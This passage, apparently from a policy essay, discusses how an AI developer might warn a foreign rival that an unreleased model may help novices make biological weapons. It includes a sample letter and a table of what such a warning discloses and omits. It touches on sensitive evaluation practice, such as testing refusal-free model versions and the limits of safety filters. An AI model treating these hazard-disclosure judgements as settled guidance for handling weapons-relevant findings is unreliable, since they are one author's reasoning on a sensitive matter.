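Sending the message in two parts is best unless telling the rival four weeks earlier does more than about 1.4 units of harm by encouraging it to build the capability. That much harm seems unlikely for a biological finding about novices, which gives a company almost nothing to sell, but is quite possible for a cyber finding.

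The rival also needs time to test its model and fix any problem it finds. SecureBio took 18 days to test GPT-6.2 Astra, so a rival warned less than about three weeks before a release has little choice but to delay it.

There are two good reasons not to send a warning on the first day. The sender should secure its own weights before it tells a foreign government, or anyone who might inform one, that it has something worth stealing. It should also tell its own government, which may know of a reason not to contact the recipient. But the sender need not wait until it is certain, because a rival could publish its weights in the weeks it takes to become certain. An early message should state how confident the sender is, so that a later correction does less damage.

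### A message to a foreign developer

Imagine an American developer whose unreleased model may help novices with biological weapons. A Chinese company with a model of similar general ability has announced that it will publish the weights in 30 days. The American company could write:

> We have an unreleased model that may significantly help people with basic laboratory training to make a known biological weapon. We are not certain, but an outside tester has examined the model and also cannot rule this out. We did not train the model for this. The ability seems to have come with general improvements, so other models of similar strength may have it. You plan to publish the weights of your next model on 31 March, and we suggest that you first test a version that does not refuse requests. The public tests on the attached list are a good start, but our own early results were misleadingly low,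 and we saw the problem only after about 300 hours of expert work. We also attach our published description of the filters we now use, with their running costs and how often they block harmless requests. The filters work only while you host the model yourself. We have postponed our own release, which the tester named below can confirm. We made that decision alone and will keep to it whatever you decide. Our government knows about this letter.

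The letter treats each part of the finding differently:

| Part | Contains | Omits |
|---|---|---|
| Bare fact | The possible ability, and the sender's doubt | The model's name |
| Degree | Nothing beyond "significantly" | Scores and reliability |
| Threat model | The kind of user and the kind of weapon | The pathogen and the stage of the work |
| Test items | Names of public tests | Private questions |
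| Elicitation method | A version without refusals, and the hours spent | Prompts, tools and extra training |
| Training recipe | That nobody trained for the ability | Data, methods and computing power |
| Safeguards | How the filters work, and what they cost | The filters' exact rules and known ways around them |

The sender should assume that the Chinese government will read the letter, but nothing in it would help a weapons programme much. The most hazardous information in it is that the ability came with general improvements. This is also the most useful, because without it the recipient might see no reason to look for an ability it never tried to create.

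The recipient's filters may miss the requests that matter most if the sender leaves out the stage of the work. If both companies trust the same outside tester, the sender could give the tester the full threat model, and the tester could check the Chinese model without passing the details on.

Some of the wording is there for legal reasons. The letter suggests a test but doesn't propose a joint delay, and it says the sender's own postponement does not depend on the reply. The description of the filters should avoid most export problems because it is already public.

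The recipient may still suspect a trick to slow it down, but the confirmed postponement and the fact that the suggested tests are public help reduce that suspicion. The 30 days are long enough to run a test about as long as SecureBio's and decide on the weights, but not to retrain the model.

A letter about a cyber finding should probably reveal less about the sender's own model. If the sender wrote that its model could break into a hardened browser, it would be telling a competitor about a valuable product. It could instead write only that models as good at coding as the recipient's can often build exploits, and that the recipient should test for this before publishing the weights. The recipient would get most of the warning and learn almost nothing about what the sender has built. This letter would also be less alarming, and so easier to ignore.
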